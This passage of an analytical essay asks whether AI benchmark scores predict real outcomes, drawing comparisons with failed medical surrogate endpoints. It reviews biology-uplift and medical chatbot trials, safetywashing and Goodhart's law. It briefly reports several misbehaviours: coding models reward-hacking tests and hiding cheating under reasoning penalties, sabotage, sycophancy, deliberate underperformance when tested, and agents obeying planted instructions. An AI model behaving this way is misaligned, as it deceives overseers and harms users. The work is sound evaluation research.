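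A drug company could hardly afford a trial of that size, but OpenAI could run it with about 0.3 percent of its weekly users. Finding out what happened to them would be harder. OpenAI receives ratings automatically, but it can't see records of hospital admissions without users' consent, and the users harmed most are probably the least likely to answer a survey. Users might also notice the switch and guess which version they have.

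For the Google and Anthropic cases, the trial would have to randomise training runs. Two runs with the same recipe can turn out differently by chance, so comparing one run with a penalty to one without is like running a drug trial with a single patient in each group. Researchers could train perhaps twenty small models, apply the penalty to ten chosen at random, and have programmers check the finished code for shortcuts without knowing which model wrote it. They could also track how often each program later failed in use, an outcome that matters to customers.

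Sabotage is harder to study because no company should release a model it expects to sabotage its users' work. Researchers could give such a model real tasks in a closed system and count the attempts that would have succeeded if nobody had been watching. This test would still be a stand-in, with the same limits as an uplift study.

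## Do high AI benchmark scores mean that people can do more in practice?

A surrogate can mislead even when an intervention has no harmful side effect, because the expected benefit may not follow. Dalcetrapib raised HDL without torcetrapib's toxicity but left the number of cardiovascular events about the same. Similarly, people often infer from a model's high benchmark score that its users will be able to do more. Researchers have tested this inference in laboratories and clinics by recording what people achieve.

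The most worrying case is in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti recounts in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Many experts expected such models to help untrained people acquire laboratory skills, including those needed to build a dangerous virus. For that to happen, a model has to give correct advice about a real project as well as about exam questions. A beginner has to ask for the advice, recognise it when it is good and carry it out by hand. Because an incomplete virus isn't infectious, the beginner also has to succeed at every stage of building it.

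### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the whole sequence at once. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

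The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks that together resemble how a virologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The rates for the individual tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

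| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The one-sided P-value for the main endpoint is 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76 percent of the time.

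Only nine people completed the task, too few to show much about the size of the effect. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead by 5 to 4. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had about a one in three chance of detecting it. About 250 people in each group would have given an 80 percent chance.

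The results on individual tasks are more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model that pools the five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability of some benefit. They added this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned ones with little statistical power. The AI group's lead at 21 steps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead at each later step.

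So the best estimate is a modest benefit, yet about as many people finished the core tasks with AI as without it. This may be due entirely to chance. Or AI may have mostly helped people who were going to fail later anyway. Growing cells was the easiest core task, and 53 people managed it with AI, compared with 42 without. The 11 extra people may have been those who needed the most help, which would make them the least likely to complete the two harder tasks.

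### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results were known, to predict the share of each group that would finish all three core tasks. They surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet |
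|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial measured the effect of AI imprecisely, but its result clearly contradicts these forecasts. If the true completion rate with AI had been 27 percent, about 21 people would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. If the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16 percent, the chance would still have been less than one in 200.

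The virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated what beginners can do without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the completion rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double. The comparison is noisy because there were only 17 virologists, but it shows that predicting a model's effect on its users requires a good estimate of how they would do without it, which a benchmark score does not provide. Righetti considers the new baseline one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about it so widely.

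### Where the help ran out

Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, which might explain the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when beginners answered questions from eight biology benchmarks instead of doing lab work. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone. So beginners can get a good deal of a model's knowledge out of it, at least when someone else has written the questions.

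In the laboratory, beginners had to work out for themselves what to ask, and the models' answers were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a re-analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did slightly worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and method, a problem that a model can solve on paper.

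Many of the 60 people who got this far requested the right materials along with others, then used the wrong ones. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials because they had requested them. Only 12 people completed the task, or 21 percent of the 56, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the manual work. But according to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, then 41 percent of the people who could have succeeded did so.

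With better advice, all 60 might have chosen correctly. If 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people with AI would have completed the task, compared with the 14 who did so without AI. The true figure would probably have been lower, since the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and such people would also do better at the bench. CAST had a similar confounding problem. Even so, part of the gap between the model's score and its effect arose before the lab work began, because the model, which outscored most virologists on prepared questions, did not reliably give beginners the right answer when they asked a real question.

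A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large for the AI group about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, four people with AI had finished. The paper reports three in the other group, but its own counts add up to two. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the pilot did not measure what beginners can do alone.

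The pilot is more useful for its observations. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers conclude that studies like theirs should record how AI helps or hinders people at each stage rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and tasks vary too much. A detailed record can explain a result, as the notebooks from the larger trial did, but without that trial, the pilot would have left the impression that AI triples a beginner's chance of success.

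### Are beginners the right people to study?

A common objection to these trials is that beginners are not the most likely attackers. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had advanced training in science, and US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on an army researcher. People with some training may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which a model can supply, and they are better at spotting bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to work in a subject they don't know. If so, a model could make trained people more dangerous well before it helps beginners, and a trial with beginners would give false reassurance.

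On the other hand, there are far more beginners than trained biologists, so even a small chance of success among them could matter. The best-trained people may also gain little, because they could already do the work. The evidence on trained people is mostly about writing. In a 2026 Anthropic test, biologists with PhDs wrote clearly better plans for a dangerous project with Anthropic's model than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Laboratory experiments have tested AI's ideas, but not how much AI helps trained people. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes suggested by GPT-5 made a standard procedure for assembling DNA 79 times more efficient. The result shows that a model's suggestions can work in a laboratory, but not how much more a biologist can do with the model, because nobody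 compared biologists who used it with biologists who didn't.

Righetti agrees that the trial covers only one kind of threat and that trials with experts will be harder. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ a lot from one another, and success is hard to define when the project is new. Medical researchers account for differences between patients by running crossover trials, where each patient takes both treatments in random order. Biologists could likewise do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without.

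The trial may also have underestimated what beginners could do. Righetti points out that its results depended on the participants' skill in using AI as well as the models' ability. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have commented on a photograph of a failed experiment. Determined people with more time might learn to use the models better, and others might build tools that make the models easier to use. But the trial also made the work easier for both groups by giving them a fully equipped laboratory, which few attackers would have.

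### Patients who consult a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tests the same inference in medicine, where the goal is benign. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which chatbots scored 95 percent and the people consulting them 34 percent. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten cases written by doctors, then say what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

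People with a chatbot did no better than the fourth group, which had none, at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high without a chatbot (1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of the people without a chatbot succeeded, compared with about a third of those with one. A tool that scored 95 percent by itself therefore left its users worse informed than an ordinary search did.

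The researchers read the conversations to find out why. Users often left out important symptoms, and their first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 sampled conversations. The chatbots suggested about two conditions on average, only a third of which were correct. The users' final lists were hardly more accurate. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

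Raman and colleagues broke down the fall in accuracy from 95 to 34 percent. Accuracy dropped to 83 percent when the models received patients' own descriptions instead of the doctors' complete ones, and to 64 percent in conversations with several messages. A better benchmark could have detected this 31-point drop. The other 30 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer, so only an experiment with real people could have revealed that loss. The exact split comes from one study and may not hold elsewhere.

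Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without real users would have predicted their results. For each of the three models on each of the ten cases, they compared performance with users to the model's score on medical exam questions about the same topics. The exam scores were higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons and largely unrelated to how well users did, so they were a poor surrogate in this study. When a model simulated the patient instead, the results were better than those of real users and only weakly correlated with them.

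The participants were not ill, and some may have made little effort because the headache was imaginary. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to think clearly. Researchers have to follow patients to find out whether AI advice improves health.

### AI advice in Nigerian and Kenyan clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in conditions closer to real care. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients, wrote a plan for tests and treatment, and then revised it after reading feedback from the model. The study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists the model as OpenAI's o1-mini. A doctor then examined the same patient independently, treated them, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covers 660 visits,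 but the ratings come only from the 491 after the researchers fixed an error in the order of the plans.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients in response to the model's feedback, and after 95 percent of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients also preferred the revised plans, and judged the share with errors to be about 16 percentage points lower.

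The doctors who had seen the patients found almost no improvement. They found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the feedback lowered this by about one percentage point, a difference well within chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but the number of unhelpful tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Laboratory tests on the same patients gave a similar result. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect more cases of any of the three conditions. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought them closer to the doctor's plan.

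If the researchers had relied on satisfaction or on reviews of the notes, they would have concluded that the tool worked. But the treating doctors' ratings don't measure patients' health either. Much of the disagreement between them and the academic doctors concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors may have been right to expect a long-term benefit from that treatment. The study can't settle this, because for ethical reasons no patient was treated based on the AI advice.

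*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a trial of AI-assisted care for patients in Kenya. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who are clinicians with a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics. For 52 of them, the electronic record system included a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes and warn of possible mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days.

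Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the notes written with AI as better. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI partly because the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the AI group's odds of failure were 23 percent lower, with an interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

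This is weak evidence of a benefit and no evidence of harm. The main difficulty is that 98 percent of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, so even much better decisions could help only a few within two weeks. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, and the researchers cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them.

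An earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found a similar pattern across 39,849 visits. A summary of that study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reports 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI. Eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others did not feel better, a difference that was not significant. Both studies are compatible with a small benefit to patients, which is roughly what we would expect if the errors that AI prevented were mostly harmless.

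### Do the results still apply to newer models?

Developers have since replaced every model in these trials with more capable ones. Righetti notes that four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. Whether newer models would change the results depends on why each trial found no effect, and so does the size of any change. Better models should remove failures caused by wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the costly mistakes in the 2025 conversations and handle badly written questions better. A model that asks patients about missing symptoms could also recover some of the information that Bean's participants left out. But no model can reduce treatment failures among patients who would have recovered anyway.

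For the same reason, these results are less alarming than CAST. Except for Bean and colleagues' finding on naming conditions, AI did not clearly make people do worse. Most studies found an effect smaller than the scores had suggested, or too small to detect. This resembles diagram B, in which the surrogate contributes to the outcome but other causes matter too. In biology, the gap between scores and what people can do makes a high score a false alarm, but that may not last, since a stronger model can close the gap.

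Recent evidence on newer models is again mostly scores. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to real laboratory work than exam questions are, but no beginners take part. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result of the first trial and asked them to predict the result of a repeat. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

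Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of building two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Each trial would add a point to a plot of benchmark scores against effects on people, like the plots statisticians use for drugs. For beginners in the laboratory, the plot has two points, and one of them is based on ten people.

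## How does an AI score differ from a laboratory marker?

Righetti's proposed plot would use past cases to learn how a benchmark score relates to the outcome, much as cardiologists do with LDL readings. This works only if the relation stays stable. In AI, several things can change the relation that rarely affect laboratory markers, but AI developers can also collect evidence about it faster than drug companies can.

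### Capability as a hidden cause

Healthier patients tend to do well on many measurements at once, which is partly why easily suppressed heartbeats looked protective in CAST. More capable AI models likewise do well on many tests at once, including tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strong this link is. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into the one weighted sum that best separates the models. This capability score accounted for 71 percent of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, with all safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

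| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
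| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the top three rows behave like capability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study did too. The researchers call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer can do this with one of these safety benchmarks simply by training a larger model.

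The larger model would probably also be more sycophantic and have more knowledge of weapons. The models that did best on TruthfulQA mostly had the most knowledge useful for biological weapons, so an analyst who took truthfulness as a sign of general safety would have been wrong about the direction of misuse risk.

A high correlation with capability shows only that a benchmark adds little information beyond a general exam. It doesn't prove that the benchmark is bad, because more capable models may really be more truthful, in which case capability is a cause of safety as well as a confounder.

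For one measure, algebra shows exactly how capability gets in. The Brier score tests whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It averages the squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. If a model is right a share $p$ of the time and always states confidence $q$, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{accuracy only}}.$$

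A model that is right 90 percent of the time but always claims 80 percent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.10, with 0.01 coming from miscalibration and 0.09 from its error rate. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent is perfectly calibrated but gets a worse score, 0.24. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

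If a developer compares two training methods on the same model, $p$ hardly changes, so the Brier score works well. Capability is therefore a bigger confounder when comparing different models than when testing one model before and after adding a safeguard.

### What the 2026 audits found

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents and two knowledge exams. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads logs of agents' work and labels each log safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe logs the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge exam, while the share of harmless logs the model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16.

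F1 also rewards a model that makes no distinctions. Since 52.7 percent of the logs are unsafe, a program that labels every log unsafe catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} = 0.69.$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that.

Another of the four, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete, so a model that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score among 18 models but came second to last on an exam in graduate-level science, and the safety score alone can't show how much of its apparent safety was incompetence.

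Three of the benchmarks ranked those 18 models differently, so a developer's choice of benchmark can decide which model looks safest. The researchers also warn about small samples, because a clear trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared with 18 (0.02).

Exam results predicted success at simulated customer service (0.60) but had no consistent relation to safe behaviour. Models with better exam results were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and exam results had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, these two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34. AgentHarm scores predicted resistance to jailbreaks at 0.72 even after adjustment for exam results. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but the result shows that a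 safety score can measure something besides knowledge. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together.

Even a benchmark score that doesn't mainly reflect capability may combine several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a widely used suite from Stanford. Three of the suite's four relevant datasets couldn't separate the 81 models, because nearly all of the models passed nearly every item. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 percent.

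If a single tendency explained HarmBench results, one number for each model should predict which of the 398 items it passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their best statistical model with one trait had a prediction error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. The copyright trait was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a text depends on having memorised it. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the items, so a developer that removed protected books from the training data could raise its HarmBench score without making the model more likely to refuse a dangerous request. The total HDL reading has a similar problem, since it adds together particles that may do different things.

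*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions meant to reveal social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

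Safety scores can also mislead when a model is not capable enough to give a meaningful reply. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models on suites where an automatic judge gives 1 for a safe reply, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything ambiguous. Gibberish scores 0.5, and the models' ranking changed substantially depending on how the 0.5 scores were treated. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found meaningless replies being marked as unsafe. After further training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe.

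*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, shows that most could reveal little even with perfect scoring. It classes 81 percent as testing only predefined risks, and 79 percent rely on pass or fail rates. Most also don't separate harms by severity, like a drug trial that counts a rash and a death as one event each. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justify their scale.

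### Training towards the score

An AI developer can adjust a model many thousands of times, each time in the direction that raises a score. Drug companies also screen molecules for their effect on a marker, but a molecule's properties are fixed once they have chosen it.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a collapse can happen.

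Regressional Goodhart arises from picking high scores. Suppose a score $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves around zero with variances $a$ and $b$. The expected goal at a given score is then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{a}{a+b}\,m.$$

If ability and measurement error have equal variance across versions of a model, a version that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the score.

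Discounting a score fails when errors are rare but very large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which very large errors occur when the goal's value is low, so selecting ever higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum. A coding model that ends a test early and reports success produces roughly this kind of error, because it earns full marks for a program that may do nothing.

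In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held over the usual range breaks down beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's limit.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a score without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. In that case, training a model to write longer answers would not make them more informative.

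In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. In the standard example, the British in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. In AI, a developer that wants a high ranking may train on the test questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a benchmark score indicates general ability only if the model did not train on the benchmark's data, and that outsiders often can't tell whether it did. The model itself can also exploit the measure. The 2022 paper described its models as too weak for that, but the coding model in Anthropic's experiment did it routinely.

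These variants overlap only partly with Fleming and DeMets's diagrams.

| Goodhart variant | Closest medical case | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Diagram B, where the surrogate is only one of several causes of the outcome | Partial. Both promise too much, but B can happen with a single drug that nobody selected |
| Extremal | Blood sugar in ACCORD | Good, but none of the four diagrams shows it |
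| Causal | Diagram A, where the surrogate and the outcome have separate paths | Good |
| Adversarial | None | Arteries don't have goals |
| None | Diagram C, where a useful drug leaves the surrogate unchanged | Goodhart's law is about scores that rise |
| None | Diagram D, where the drug harms by another route | See below |

Diagram D is the most important mismatch because it covers CAST and torcetrapib. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of causal Goodhart, manipulating a score breaks its link to the goal but need not worsen the outcome the score is meant to track. In diagram D, the intervention itself does harm, even if the score measures the goal as well as before. The penalties on written reasoning, deliberate at OpenAI and accidental at Google, look like causal Goodhart, since the wording improved while signs of cheating remained. The sabotage that followed Anthropic's coding training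 belongs to diagram D. An analyst who looked only for gaming of the score could therefore miss side effects unrelated to the score.

### During and after the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore includes deliberate underperformance among the reasons a test can miss a model's abilities.

Even an accurate result can go out of date. In medicine this happens mainly with infections, as when HIV became resistant to zidovudine. In AI it can happen because people who misuse models learn from failure and from one another. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a poor result on a stand-in task is reassuring only if anyone who can do the dangerous task can also do the stand-in. If an attacker finds a route that doesn't require the stand-in skill, this no longer holds, even though the score hasn't changed.

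Defenders adapt too. If software companies fix the kinds of flaws that a hacking benchmark contains, the same score will correspond to less harm, and an analyst who relies on the old relationship between score and harm will overestimate the danger.

Users can also change a model after the test by adding tools or, if the model is open, training it further. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small open models on harmless material such as school mathematics and science questions. The rate of harmful replies generally rose in the first two rounds of training and then fell. By the end, on average, one model was more harmful than at the start, two were about the same and one was less harmful. A user could not have predicted from the original safety score which of these changes to expect.

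The mix of requests can also shift. The review of 210 benchmarks multiplies a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in a public collection of real chats. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm, which make up about 5 in 10,000 real requests. That implies that about one in every 100,000 real requests is a self-harm request the model doesn't refuse. If self-harm requests became ten times as common, that share would rise tenfold with the refusal rate still at 97.8 percent.

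A company that runs A/B tests only on doubtful changes may not notice such a drift. Schultzberg shows that the results of those tests can look the same as before even after large gains in score have stopped helping users.

### Faster evidence, for common outcomes

Software companies have an advantage over drug companies because they change their products constantly and can often randomise users at little cost. Whenever a company measures a change's effect on both the score and the users, it adds a point to the kind of plot medical statisticians use to judge a surrogate. The bone density analysis rested on 22 trials that took decades to accumulate. Schultzberg's worked example assumes a record of 200 past changes to one chatbot, which a busy company could probably build in a few years.

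Such a record can mislead in both directions. In the example, true effects on the score explain 60 percent of the variation in true effects on users. But only 80 percent of the variation in measured score effects is real, and only half of the variation in measured user effects, because each A/B test is small. The raw data would therefore show

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24,$$

and the company might discard a good score. Since it knows roughly how noisy each measurement is, it can subtract the noise and recover the 60 percent.

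Adding test questions doesn't remove a bias in the automatic judge that grades the answers, and it can make a company more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose an old chatbot answers 72 percent of questions correctly and a new one 70 percent. The judge recognises 90 percent of correct answers from either. It wrongly accepts 10 percent of the old chatbot's mistakes but 20 percent of the new one's, because they are more fluent. The old chatbot scores 67.6 percent and the new one 69 percent, so the new one scores 1.4 points higher although its accuracy is 2 points lower.

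As with drugs, past evidence that a score predicts outcomes may not apply to a new kind of change. For example, a relation learned from 200 small edits to a chatbot's instructions may not hold when the company replaces the underlying model.

The advantage is greatest for outcomes that happen every day, such as whether a customer's problem gets solved. Companies have no comparable record of biological attacks or large thefts, which are too rare to show up in an A/B test. Even for common outcomes, companies may record only what is easy to collect, as OpenAI did when it relied on users' ratings of the sycophantic update.

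### Are the drug disasters a fair comparison?

Someone who trusts benchmarks could object that CAST and torcetrapib are famous because they were unusual. Doctors have relied successfully on blood pressure, LDL and the amount of HIV in the blood for decades, and nobody knows what share of surrogates fail. If most of them work, medical history is a reason to expect AI scores to work too.

But doctors trust those markers because outcome trials tested them repeatedly, with different drugs. Researchers have hardly begun to test AI scores this way. Desai and colleagues write that "few, if any" benchmarks have been properly checked to see whether they measure what their names suggest, which is an easier test than predicting harm. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) says that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real outcomes they are supposed to represent. According to the *International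 AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. The report cites a medical study in which models with strong scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Some medical researchers use AI models as surrogates. They train a model on untreated patients to predict a clinical outcome, then use its predictions before and after treatment to judge a drug. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that the properties that make a model predict well differ from those that make it a good surrogate.

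We can infer little about AI scores from the success of blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint, because blood pressure has been validated and most AI scores have never been tested in the same way. This lack of validation doesn't show that AI scores mislead.

The objection is strongest for scores that are close to the outcome, like the amount of HIV in the blood. AgentDojo, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues audited, plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, then checks the state of a simulated workplace to see whether the agent carried them out. That result is only a few steps from a real theft of data, far fewer than separate a virology exam score from an epidemic.

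## How should a risk model use a score that may mislead?

An analyst estimating the harm from a new AI system often has several scores but no outcome data. The analyst can specify how much a change in a score should change the estimate of harm, and how uncertain that relationship is. Leaving the scores out would waste the most recent evidence, and copying them into the risk model would assume that they track harm.

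### From a score to an estimate of harm

Statisticians express such a link as a likelihood function. For each possible value of an unknown quantity, it gives the probability of the evidence. Here the evidence is the change in a danger score, $x$, and the unknown is the change in real harm, $h$. Both are natural logarithms of ratios, so a halving is −0.693, a doubling is +0.693 and no change is 0. An analyst might assume

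$$x \mid h \sim N(0.72h,\ 0.72^2).$$

An intervention that changes harm by $h$ changes the score by $0.72h$ on average, with a standard deviation of 0.72 because scores also respond to things unrelated to harm. Under this function, a halved score is 1.5 times as probable if a safeguard halved harm as if it left harm unchanged, and 3.8 times as probable as if it doubled harm. A halved score is therefore evidence of a benefit, but not strong evidence.

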